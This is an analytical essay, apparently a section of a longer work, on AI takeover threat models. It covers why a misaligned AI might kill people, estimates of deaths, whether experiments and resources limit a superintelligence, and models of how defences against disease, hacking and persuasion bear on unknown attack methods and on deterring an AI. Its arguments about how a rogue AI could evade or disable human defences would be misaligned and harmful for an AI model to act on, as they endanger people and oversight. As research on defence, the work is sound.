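In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gave two reasons why an AI completely indifferent to humanity would kill people. The first is that people are in the way of things it could use. It would burn the living world for energy, and if it enclosed the sun to collect all its light, the Earth would freeze. The second is that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, and Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill them than to watch them forever.

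The energy gained from burning living things would be small. Soares estimated from memory that burning the life on a square metre would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area, and the AI would gain it only once. The argument about precaution depends on how strong the AI is. One reader replied that superintelligent guards for every human would take few resources compared with keeping the humans alive. But an AI that had only just won might not be able to spare the guards.

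Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under the post. He put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 percent, and complained that the post did a bad job of explaining why the chance wasn't 1 percent. He thought that if an indifferent AI killed people, it would most likely do so by wrecking the climate through rapid industrial growth. Keeping the Earth habitable might slow the AI down by about a month, and he guessed that it would lose between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space as a result. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and honouring gods they don't believe in.

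If the cost is that low, even a slight preference for keeping people alive would be enough to save them, and a slight preference for killing them would be enough to do the opposite. Christiano therefore thought Soares had skipped the most important question. He listed three reasons for killing that he considered more likely than pure indifference:

- AIs at war with each other might grab resources from people, because a few days' advantage could decide who wins;
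- a weak AI might kill people during the takeover, to carry out a threat or because it couldn't make sure of them in any other way; and
- an AI might want something in particular that conflicts with our survival, such as turning the Earth into a data centre, or might simply dislike people.

Soares answered that he had only meant to explain what an indifferent AI would do. He thought an AI was moderately likely to care slightly about something like humans, but he expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of us, as people who protect nature might reshape it to their own taste. He counted that as killing us. He and Christiano therefore disagree mainly about what an AI that cares a little would do, and nobody has an example that would settle the question.

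### How many would die

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research gave estimates for these possibilities in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he called low-effort and very speculative. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about 50 percent of people to die on average and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent. He counts some changes made to people's brains against their will as death, and counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years.

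The table shows how the main causes contribute. The figures for the takeover itself assume that industry hasn't already caused extinction.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15 percent | about 30 percent of people die on average |
| The AI wants to kill or alter people | 4 percent | 8 percent chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5 percent | about 25 percent of people die on average |

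The chances of extinction add up to about 25 percent. In the remaining 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds about another quarter of humanity to the expected deaths.

Greenblatt's figure for industrial growth depends on whether the AI would have some small reason to spare people. Like Lifland, he thinks the AI might care about them a little or hope for a reward from aliens, and he puts the chance of some such reason at about 85 percent. He sees about a 20 percent chance that such a small reason wouldn't be enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing other AIs, or never acts on such a minor wish. So the chance that people have this protection and it works is about 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70 percent. One reader who followed the same reasoning gave only a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would care at all, which lowers the result to about 10 percent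 and makes extinction the likely outcome. Nobody has evidence that clearly favours either estimate.

Greenblatt has also changed his estimates. In an earlier comment on Soares's post, he gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. Together these make extinction about 33 percent likely after a takeover. He later lowered the 50 percent to 20 percent. These figures are guesses, and the changes are about as large as the differences he was trying to measure.

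Levin gave a more pessimistic reply in 2026, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*. He expects a takeover to kill either few people or nearly everyone. He argued that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and would either beat the AI early or provoke it into exterminating them. Societies also tend to hold up well until their defences fail, and then losses rise suddenly. He compared a takeover to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

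The comparison with airliners is weak because everyone on a plane is in the same crash, while people live all over the world in very different conditions. It also isn't clear that people would fight. In *AI 2027* hardly anyone suspects anything until the AI has already won, and an AI that could easily defeat a rebellion might not need to exterminate the rebels. Levin's point about rationality is stronger. Today's AIs often misbehave in confused or self-destructive ways, so a calculation that sparing people means giving up only a billionth of the universe may be a poor guide to what a rogue AI would do.

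Across all outcomes, including those without a takeover, Levin gives a 29 percent chance that everyone dies or only a tiny group survives in something like a zoo, an 8 percent chance that between 1 and 99 percent of people die, and a 63 percent chance that fewer than 1 percent die. He says this implies that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average. That figure follows if takeovers happen only in the first two cases and about half of humanity dies in the second, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is about 0.89. Levin therefore seems to give almost no chance to a takeover that spares nearly everyone, the outcome that makes Greenblatt's average so much lower.

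Greenblatt and Levin agree that the difference between their estimates shouldn't change what most people do about AI, because a takeover would be terrible even if everyone survived it. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, since they would find it harder to win without doing so, and he thinks earlier failed attempts could kill many people too. Defences that can't prevent a takeover in the long run could still reduce those deaths, and protection against engineered disease is an obvious candidate.

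## The case that experiments and resources limit what intelligence can do

An AI that takes control by doing ordinary work doesn't have to invent anything, but Demski's argument against Buterin relies on an unknown method. Some critics argue that to find such a method, an AI would have to test its ideas in the physical world, using equipment and materials that belong to other people, and that greater intelligence would only partly shorten the testing. If they are right, this limit applies to unknown methods as much as to known ones.

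### Systems too complex to predict

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that AI could cause extinction, and he explained why in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Understanding AI. He takes the prospect of superhuman AI seriously and agrees with them that people can't design AI models to follow instructions predictably. He thinks their weakest claim is that a superhuman AI would gain enough power over the physical world to kill everyone.

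Lee's main objection is that two claims in Yudkowsky and Soares's book are in tension. They say that engineers grow AIs instead of crafting them, so nobody can foresee what the AIs will be like. They compare this with evolution, which gave peacocks long tails even though the tails make it harder to escape from predators. If evolution started again from nearly the same point, they write, the result would be wildly different, and "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are". Yet they also guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA", after which it could design new forms of life. Lee argues that if some systems are too complex for any amount of cleverness to predict, living things are probably among them. An AI would then have to make something, see what it did and try again, which is slow and error-prone. He thinks the same is true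 of wars, elections and cultural change.

This tension isn't a contradiction, because making something that works can be easier than predicting what an unguided process will produce. Farmers bred better chickens long before anyone had heard of genes, even though nobody could have predicted that evolution would produce the peacock. But the farmers needed many generations of trial and error, so the example supports Lee about the pace.

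Some of his readers argued about chaos theory, which deals with systems where a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different result. One wrote that for this reason no AI will ever forecast the weather much further ahead than we can now. Another, in the Understanding AI comments, quoted a reply by the writer Gwern, which argued that the sensitivity that makes a chaotic system hard to predict also makes it easier to steer, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect. Fast reactions can also make up for poor predictions. For example, the hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is so chaotic that it would disperse within milliseconds, but fairly simple control systems can hold it in place because they react very fast.

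An AI that thought thousands of times faster than people might manage a battle or a market in the same way. But a fusion reactor has sensors and powerful magnets all around the gas. Without similar means to observe and influence an army or a population, the AI could not control it just by thinking faster. Gwern's reply therefore overcomes the limit on prediction only for an AI that already has the resources to intervene.

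### From intelligence to power

Lee thinks a lack of resources would be a serious problem for a rogue AI, which would start with far fewer than governments and large companies have. This is one reason he rejects comparisons with chess, where both players start with the same pieces. He gives two examples from the Second World War. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped the United States build the atomic bomb, and the mathematician Alan Turing helped Britain read encrypted German messages, but none of them gained much political power. Only a government could enrich the uranium or intercept the messages, so leaders who were less brilliant than their scientists easily stayed in charge.

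These examples show that a decisive discovery can need a government behind it. They are weaker evidence that the discoverers couldn't have taken power, because the discoverers weren't trying to. Someone with few resources can also gain the use of many, as Szilard did when he helped start the American project by drafting a letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed. An AI that persuasive wouldn't need to own a uranium plant, but it would depend on people who could change their minds.

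Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made a more general criticism in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit, and to assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similarly large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their spectacular power over the world. Davis answered that much larger increases had occurred earlier, in our ancestors, without that effect. Bostrom expected an advanced AI to compare to us as we compare to a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it compared to us more as an elephant does to a mouse.

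He was equally unimpressed by speed. If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, he wrote, the slower one can still do everything the faster one can in ten times the time.

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) replied that Bostrom had never claimed an AI would be all-powerful. Humans aren't all-powerful either, but our intelligence and accumulated knowledge give us a decisive advantage over chimpanzees. Bostrom was specifically worried about an AI's ability to save time. AI scientists who thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour, and 250,000 years in three months. MIRI compared them to someone who travels a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they want, and who might become one of the most powerful people alive.

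In the comparison, the traveller brings the technology along, which Lee thinks an AI would lack. A traveller with only the knowledge would first have to find the ores, build the furnaces and persuade people to help. MIRI partly conceded this in a note. It wrote that if a breakthrough required a huge particle accelerator, the cost of building it might limit an AI more than its thinking speed did, and people would find it easier to monitor the AI. But MIRI thought nobody should gamble on such obstacles arising.

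### How much faster thinking would help

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on experiments. Suppose they take up a share *f* of a project's time and nobody can hurry them, while an AI does everything else *k* times faster than people would. The project then takes (1 − *f*)/*k* + *f* of the time it used to, so:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*)/*k* + *f*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it can run faster. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than people. With *k* at 10,000, the results are:

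| Share of the project that is experiment | Speed-up | Time for a project that would take people 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | about 2 | 30 years |
| 10 percent | about 10 | 6 years |
| 1 percent | about 99 | 7 months |

The speed-up can never exceed 1/*f*, however fast the thinking becomes. Going from 10,000 times human speed to MIRI's million would raise the middle figure only from 9.99 to 10.00. If 1 percent of the work were experiments that nobody could speed up, MIRI's AI scientists would get through 25 years of research in three months, rather than 250,000 years of it. That would still be alarming, but a rival or a government could follow 25 years of progress much more easily than 250,000.

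Yudkowsky and Soares accept that speeding up one part of a task speeds up the whole task by less. On their book's website, under *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they describe a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the shop and back and one hour spent in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster. They think this example makes the problem look worse than it is, because a good enough thinker can also shorten the hour in the shop.

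### Getting by with fewer experiments

An AI might be able to spend less time on experiments in several ways. It might realise that old observations already contain the answer. It might think of a quicker test that is just as reliable, or run many rough tests at once. It could combine several experiments and do the extra thinking needed to untangle the results. Or it could skip the test and build something that works whichever of its guesses is true.

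If all this makes the experimental part of a project *m* times faster, the formula becomes:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*)/*k* + *f*/*m*)

If half of a project is experiment and *k* is still 10,000, the speed-up is about 2 when *m* is 1, about 20 when *m* is 10, and about 198 when *m* is 100. Lee could accept that value of *k* and still say that in biology and politics *f* is large and *m* will stay small. Yudkowsky and Soares think that intelligence raises *m* as well as *k*. Davis was willing to grant a large *k* and denied only that saving time is a new kind of power.

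Their best evidence that thought can replace experiment is the contrast between software and space probes. Programmers test constantly because they lose almost nothing when a test fails. Engineers can't do that with a space probe, so they work much harder to get it right before launch, and they equip it to run experiments that nobody has thought of yet. People clearly think more when testing is expensive. But engineers can plan a probe's flight in such detail because they know the relevant physics extremely well, and Lee objects that nobody has comparable knowledge of living things or societies.

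The Human Genome Project is a more mixed example. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and scientists did most of the mapping in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. This late speedup shows how much researchers can gain by working on whatever is slowing them down. But it came after about 11 years of work, and the whole project was only about 1.15 times faster than planned.

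Yudkowsky and Soares also point to Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little data. They say careful thinkers didn't have to wait for the eclipse measurements of 1919, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's didn't. This is a good example of old data containing an answer nobody had seen. But astronomers had collected those data over many years, and gravity follows an unusually simple law.

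One of Lee's readers thought Yudkowsky had taken this kind of reasoning too far in 2008, when he wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. Another reader defended him, arguing that a very good thinker might be suspicious of Newton's gravity because it acts instantly over any distance. Yudkowsky had claimed only that general relativity would be one hypothesis, and perhaps not the leading one. An AI that can think of the right theory that early can also think of many wrong ones, and it needs evidence to choose among them.

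### Molecular machines as a test case

Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario relied on molecular nanotechnology, which would use machines the size of large molecules to build things by placing other molecules exactly. In the most ambitious versions, the machines could also copy themselves. Molecular nanotechnology is a useful test of the two views because scientists have tried to take the first steps toward it in a laboratory.

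In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that small factories that copy themselves must be possible because nature is full of them. Algae are tiny factories that run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. Every living cell contains ribosomes, which follow genetic instructions to assemble proteins, and proteins can build harder materials, such as bone.

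They also argue that a good designer could improve on nature. Evolution mostly has to work through small changes that are each useful on their own, and it can't start again. A giraffe has a nerve about fifteen feet long that runs from its brain down its neck, around an artery near the heart and back up to its throat, because it inherited that route from fish ancestors, in which the route was short. A designer who could make several changes at once would move the nerve.

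Living things are strong evidence that self-copying machines can exist, but weaker evidence about how far such machines could outperform life. The post *Grey goo is unlikely* points out that large temperature differences can't last at the tiny scale of these machines, which rules out some manufacturing methods. The machines would also run short of any rare material they needed, much as a lack of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria.

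Yudkowsky and Soares cite the physicist Richard Feynman to show that people can predict a technology from what nature already does. In 1959, knowing how compactly DNA stores information, he calculated that every book ever written could fit into a speck of dust. They estimate that modern memory cards are within a factor of about a thousand of that density. Feynman was right about what was possible, but one of the world's largest industries needed more than sixty years of building and testing to get that close. The example therefore also shows that a correct prediction can come decades before a working machine.

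They accept that an early superhuman AI might not be able to build everything physics allows. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could, because the problem seems to them mostly a matter of thinking, and they don't expect testing to take very long. In the formula, they are guessing that *f* is small or *m* is large. They add that their book doesn't depend on this guess and that its story deliberately avoids giving the AI a general ability to build with atoms.

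### What happened in the laboratory

A computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the research in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). "Diamondoid bacteria" is Yudkowsky's name for his imagined machines, and titotal couldn't find the term in any scientific paper. But some scientists had tried to work out how to build diamond-like structures by using mechanical force to place molecules precisely, whereas chemists normally let molecules bump into each other at random.

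Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle were the main figures in this effort, which began in the early 2000s. They planned to place a few atoms first, then build complex structures, then do many such operations at once, and finally build a factory that could make almost anything, including another factory. They hoped to finish everything but the factory by 2023 and to have factories on sale by 2030. When a critic listed physical obstacles in 2008, they called several of them "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers" in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (Freitas and Merkle, 2008).

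Nearly all their published work was theoretical. One paper described simulations of a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool has to form a chemical bond with the atoms and then break it, which titotal compares to gluing a brick to your hand, gluing the brick to a wall and tearing your hand away. In most of the simulations, the atoms came away with the tool. A later paper reported a more advanced simulation in which the best version of the tool worked every time, but titotal found this hard to believe. An experiment could have shown whether the tool worked.

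Only one experimental team joined the project. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, told titotal that his group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of its surface. Without good images, they couldn't have known whether an atom had landed in the right place. They switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare, and flipped a tiny switch by mechanical force. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s, before anyone had placed a single pair of carbon atoms on diamond.

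The calculations about the best tool were useless in practice because nobody could see the surface well enough to use one. Lee expects surprises like this, though not everyone was surprised. Moriarty had warned in a 2004 debate that even the simplest of these reactions was "practically near-impossible". An AI that knew as much about laboratories as he did might have avoided the dead end, but his knowledge came from years of doing experiments, many of which had failed.

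titotal guessed that factories of this kind were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Moriarty also thought Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. Researchers had been moving single atoms around on surfaces for 33 years, he said, and still hadn't used the technique to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure. Believers in the technology have been far too optimistic before. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive by 2010 at the latest.

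Other work at a similar scale has gone better, especially with DNA, which researchers have folded into cubes, flasks and a device that targeted tumours in mice. In the LessWrong comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal said that the post had examined only one method proposed by Yudkowsky and had never claimed to debunk AI risk as a whole.

### What would hold up a million superintelligences

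Kokotajlo replied to titotal that the question was whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem in a few years, not how slowly human scientists had progressed. Both were at least 95 percent confident that some self-copying machine more impressive than ordinary microbes is possible, though titotal had no idea how much more impressive. They disagreed about whether diamond-like material would work, which Kokotajlo thought about 80 percent likely and titotal at most 10 percent. They also agreed that if such a factory is possible, a galaxy full of superintelligences would almost certainly manage to build it in a million years. The remaining question was how much thought, computing and experiment the job would take.

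Kokotajlo expected a million superintelligences to have brilliant ideas easily, and was unsure whether they would run short of experimental data or computing power first. titotal expected experiments to slow them down, because a laboratory staffed by people would work at a human pace, and people would have to build an automated one, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought that with an obedient country the AIs could build one in a year or two, and he put the chance of success at roughly 50 percent. He said he had made that number up and suspected that titotal had done the same.

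As the table above shows, he needs a 20-fold speed-up to fit 60 years of research into three, so experiments that can't be hurried must make up less than 5 percent of the work. This limit is probably too strict, because titotal based the 60 years on the current rate of research, and hardly anyone now works on the problem. A large, well-funded programme would go faster even without AI.

But the assumption of an obedient country matters more than the exact percentage. titotal objected that some of the country's people would warn the rest of the world. If the AIs need a whole country's help to invent the technology quickly, they must already have gone a long way towards taking control, and they might not need the technology to win. Kokotajlo wrote that if the work took ten years or more, the AIs would probably have better ways of taking over.

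Commenters on LessWrong also argued about whether thought could replace the experiments altogether. One, who runs a nanotechnology company, said that accurate simulations of the necessary reactions are far too slow and that researchers can check faster simulations only in a laboratory. Nobody has measured machines made of diamond, so an AI would have nothing like the protein data that AlphaFold learned from. Another commenter imagined 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers thinking for a billion years, with limited computing power and no useful experiments, and gave them a 40 percent chance of succeeding. The first compared this to trying to work out how many fingers he was holding up behind his back, and said they would certainly fail.

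The comparison with fingers goes too far. No theory predicts how many fingers someone will hold up, whereas physicists know the equations that govern how atoms bond. Solving those equations takes a lot of computation, but an AI might find shortcuts that people have missed. It would still need a way to check which shortcuts gave the right answers.

Eric Drexler, the engineer who first championed the technology, is more hopeful than titotal. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he recalls arguing in 1981 that protein design was the way to begin. This stayed difficult for 40 years, until AI tools removed the obstacle. His route starts with biological molecules and uses them to build better machines in stages, so the failure of the diamond experiments counts less against it. But titotal had considered such a route and doubted that biological tools would solve the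 chemical problems that come later, such as tools sticking together.

Drexler writes that the chain of developments "remains long" and includes several more generations of materials and devices. But he expects design to be the bottleneck again and AI to determine the speed of progress, though he gives no dates. This puts him closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than to Lee. He also considers the prospect less important than it might seem, because he expects AI to bring more ordinary advances in robotics and manufacturing that lead to similar results.

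### Estimating how hard a technology is

Most of the numbers in this dispute are guesses, and in July 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, suggested a way to get better ones. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) discusses a forecast by Cotra that superhuman AIs will probably have technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of starting to improve themselves. Researchers have thought hard about how capable such AIs might be, Epoch AI says, but very little about how difficult the technologies are. It wants a few people to do the following:

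1. Choose one technology and define it precisely.
2. State what the AIs are like, including how many there are, how fast they work and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long those AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Epoch AI also responds to the likely objection that the future is too uncertain to predict. It points out that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there, though it admits that it picked examples that came true. It answers the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence with a version of the lower-bound argument, in which researchers model a billion AIs that are only as good as human experts. If those AIs couldn't build a technology in a few years, a superintelligence still might, but the result would show which abilities the argument depends on.

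Epoch AI could think of only one public example, a study of energy by Damon Binder, a physicist at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* (2026) examines how fast a power supply could grow if robots did all the work. It starts from the energy payback time, which is how long a system takes to produce the energy used to build it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. Even if everything else were free, an economy running on such panels could not grow faster than about 10 percent a day, which means doubling in about a week.

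Large solar installations now take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them, largely because manufacturers make the panels to last for decades. Binder designed a panel that only has to last a year, a thin plastic film that robots would unroll across the ground. The table gives his results for a system that includes batteries and transmits its power 1,000 kilometres.

| What the estimate includes | Shortest doubling time |
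|---|---|
| Energy to make the panels, cables and batteries | about 7 days |
| Also the energy to make the factories | 13 days |
| Also the time to process materials and build the factories | 16 days |

Waiting soon becomes the main limit. A panel installed at sunset produces nothing until morning, and materials have to travel between factories. But even with twelve days of delay at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month for all four designs he considered. Raw materials would start to matter after a few doublings of the world's present power supply, when known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out, though he thinks there are ways around both shortages.

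If Binder is right, energy limits AI much less than suggested by one of Lee's readers, who wondered whether a superintelligence would have to spend a decade fighting for planning permission to build new power stations. But Binder doesn't account for planning permission. He also assumes plenty of robots and decades of engineering progress, including a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale and a battery catalyst that has to last a year but has so far run for only hundreds of hours. He suspects that robots and computer chips, which need longer supply chains, would slow growth more than energy would.

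His study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about resources but almost none about experiments, because it estimates how quickly machines could multiply once someone knew how to build them and leaves out the time an AI would need to find out. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), similarly objected that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder also deliberately left nanotechnology out of his main estimate. He adds that it would face many of the same physical limits, because tiny machines also have to store and move energy, although he couldn't rule out a doubling time of several days if they did everything locally.

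Growth would be slower with only the technology we already have. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would then double its output about once a year. Nautilus' *A reality check on superhuman AI* doubts that even robot factories could spread so easily, since they need parts from the rest of the economy and approval from people, who are slow. In *AI 2027*, governments solve this problem for the AIs with special economic zones. The limit on resources therefore depends partly on how much help people are willing to give.

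Even Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, which forecasts extremely fast growth, predicts that physical production will take off later than AI research and more slowly. AIs would first direct human workers, then run factories full of robots, and finally use nanotechnology. In the first stage, a misaligned AI might know how to make far more than it could build by itself. It would have to order equipment and employ people, who could notice what it was doing.

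## What defences against known methods show about unknown ones

An AI that has to order equipment and employ people leaves traces that defenders could look for without knowing what it was planning. Buterin needs his other defences to work without that knowledge too. He examined disease, hacking and persuasion because people understand them, but a superintelligence could also use methods nobody has described. Demski thought we can learn little about those methods from flaws in the known ones. He and Buterin would have to agree on one number to settle this, and a simple model shows which.

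### One attempt

This model uses invented figures only to illustrate the logic. Suppose a misaligned superintelligence gets one attempt to kill everyone and picks the method most likely to succeed. People know of three methods, each of which would work with probability 0.8. Defences cut all three to 0.2 and have no effect on anything else. Let *u* be the probability that the best unknown method would succeed. The AI's chance of success is then the larger of *u* and 0.8 without the defences, and the larger of *u* and 0.2 with them.

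| Best unknown method (*u*) | AI's chance without defences | AI's chance with defences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Two people could agree on every figure for the known methods and still disagree completely about whether the defences help. Kokotajlo is a rough example, since he accepted that a friendly AI could foil any particular strategy but feared that a more powerful AI would think of one its opponents had missed.

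Demski claimed that the AI's method would probably be better than any plan of ours. If he meant better than the known methods in an unprepared world, *u* is above 0.8 and the defences achieve nothing. If he meant only better than the known methods once people had prepared, *u* could be 0.3. The AI would then use an unknown method, as he predicted, but the defences would still have reduced its chance of success from 0.8 to 0.3.

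Nobody knows *u*, so it makes sense to assign probabilities to different values. Suppose someone thinks it is either 0.9 or 0.1 and gives the higher figure a probability of *q*. The defences then lower the AI's chance of success by 0.6 × (1 − *q*). If *q* is 0.5, the chance falls from 0.85 to 0.55. If *q* is 0.9, it still falls from 0.89 to 0.83. Six percentage points matter a great deal when everyone's life is at stake, so Buterin could be right that the defences are worth building, even if Demski is right that they offer little comfort when the remaining chance is 83 percent.

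### Guessing at the unknown number

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, suggests a way to think about unknown methods without first imagining an AI. He asks whether an all-knowing oracle could provide a simple recipe that would let a bright teenager destroy the world with $10,000 and a month's work. Whether such a "recipe for ruin" exists depends only on physics and on what people can already do. Nielsen found that many people can't conceive of one, but quite a few imaginative scientists with a broad knowledge of technology told him they found it plausible.

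One of Nielsen's examples is ice-nine, a form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that is solid at room temperature and turns any water it touches into more ice-nine. A single crystal could freeze the oceans. People sometimes object that if ice-nine were possible, the molecules in the sea would have formed it by chance long ago. Nielsen finds this only somewhat reassuring, because even a fairly simple arrangement can be too unlikely to arise by chance but still possible to design. So the Earth's long survival, though good evidence against dangers that chance can produce, is only weak evidence against those that need a designer.

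Even if such a recipe exists, Nielsen thinks an AI might greatly speed up science without finding it, because what we know now is so far from complete knowledge of the universe. His own intuition is still to be extremely concerned. A superintelligence could also pay for a far more expensive method than a teenager could, so *u* might still be high even if the oracle answered no to Nielsen's question.

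### Several attempts, and failures with a common cause

An attacker might not have to choose a single method. One commenter under Kokotajlo's post thought a superintelligence would obviously attack in several ways at once, after years of making preparation unfashionable. If the AI uses all three known methods and their chances are independent, at least one succeeds with probability:

- 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992 without defences
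- 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488 with defences

The defences still halve the AI's chance, but they leave it much higher than 0.2. Ten independent methods that each had a 0.2 chance would together give the AI a chance of about 0.89. So if the AI can make many attempts, a large number of mediocre unknown methods would be enough for Demski's argument.

Assuming that the methods fail independently favours the AI, though. Several may fail for the same reason, perhaps because none can reach people in some remote place. If they always fail together, the AI's chance of success stays at 0.2 however many it uses. And if it tries them one after another, the first failure warns everyone.

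Defences can also fail together. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that a single cause disables all of them, because they run on the same software or because people stop believing the defences are needed. The AI's chance with one attempt then rises from 0.2 to 0.35 (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2), and with all three methods it rises from 0.49 to about 0.61. Buterin's three preconditions are in effect a list of such causes. An AI that found an unknown way to disable the defences could then kill people by methods we already know.

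Variety is the obvious protection against a shared failure. In the most speculative part of his essay, Buterin imagines people moving their minds into robots and keeping a backup on Mars in a robot of a different brand "for redundancy". The same reasoning applies to air filters that work without a network connection.

### Listing channels instead of plans

So far the defences have had no effect on *u*, but a general defence, such as an air filter or a proof that a program can't be broken into, could lower it. Such a defence closes or narrows a channel, whatever the attacker sends through it. The main channels Buterin considers are air, computer networks and belief.

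Suppose the best unknown method that uses a guarded channel would succeed with probability 0.9, and the best one that avoids all guarded channels would succeed with probability 0.4. If general defences cut the first probability to 0.3, the AI would do better with the second method, so its chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.4, even if nobody discovers what the first method was. People can therefore learn something about unknown methods by examining defences against known ones, as long as both use the same channel.

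Nobody can list all the plans. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* describes several dozen ways that AI could cause a global disaster, warns that it has probably left out some of the most serious, and argues that the number it found suggests there are more. The number alone doesn't show that. It would be stronger evidence if new searches kept finding scenarios that earlier ones had missed. Defenders would also want to know whether the new scenarios reached people through new channels, because one kind of air filter might protect against a hundred different airborne diseases.

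The channels may be easier to list, because an attacker can kill someone only by getting something to the body or taking away something it needs, and the body's needs are known. Nielsen points out that we can foresee some limits on any superintelligence, such as the laws of physics. A broad list could therefore be nearly complete: what people breathe, eat, drink and touch, what strikes or heats them, and what they would die without.

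But a list that broad is hard to use, because nobody can guard everything that people touch. People can realistically guard only much narrower channels, such as the air in a building or the software that runs a power station, and these leave many gaps. Cipher designers thought they had covered their channel until Kocher showed that the time a machine takes to do its calculations can reveal the secret key.

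General defences are also limited because most channels carry something people need. A filter can remove particles without recognising an attack, because people can do without the particles. A computer has to accept its owner's instructions and reject an attacker's, so someone has to define the difference. Belief is even harder to defend, because people need to be able to change their minds for good reasons, and a defence that blocked all persuasion would also block warnings. General defences are therefore weakest for belief, yet the other defences depend on it, because people have to want filters and secure software before anyone will install them.

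Some harms don't pass through a channel that anyone could close. About 2.4 billion years ago, bacteria that released oxygen changed the whole atmosphere and, according to Nielsen, very likely poisoned much of the other life on Earth. In RAND's climate case, cleaning the air in a room wouldn't help if the planet were too hot to live on. An AI that took over gradually by buying land and factories would use trade, which people keep open on purpose.

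Defenders can also watch for the traces an attacker leaves when it gathers materials, machines and helpers. This covers more methods of attack than any filter, but it works only while people still own the factories or at least know what those factories are making.

### The chance an AI would need

A calculation can test Buterin's claim that a good chance of even partial failure would deter a powerful AI from attacking. Suppose the AI already has a share *s* of what it wants and can keep that share by leaving people alone. If it attacks, it gets everything with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. The attack is worth *p* on average, so the AI attacks only if *p* is greater than *s*.

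An AI that already had half of what it wanted would attack only if its chance of success were better than even. In the first model, if *u* is 0.1, that chance is 0.8 in an undefended world and 0.2 in a defended one, so the AI attacks only the undefended world. The defences then prevent the attack altogether, even though it might have succeeded. If *u* is 0.9, the AI attacks in both cases. Deterrence therefore also depends on *u*, or more precisely on the AI's own estimate of it, and an AI that had never tried its method might not be sure.

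By 2030 the AI in *AI 2027* has nearly everything it wants, so *s* is close to 1. If it could lose everything in a failed attack, it should attack only if it is almost certain to win.

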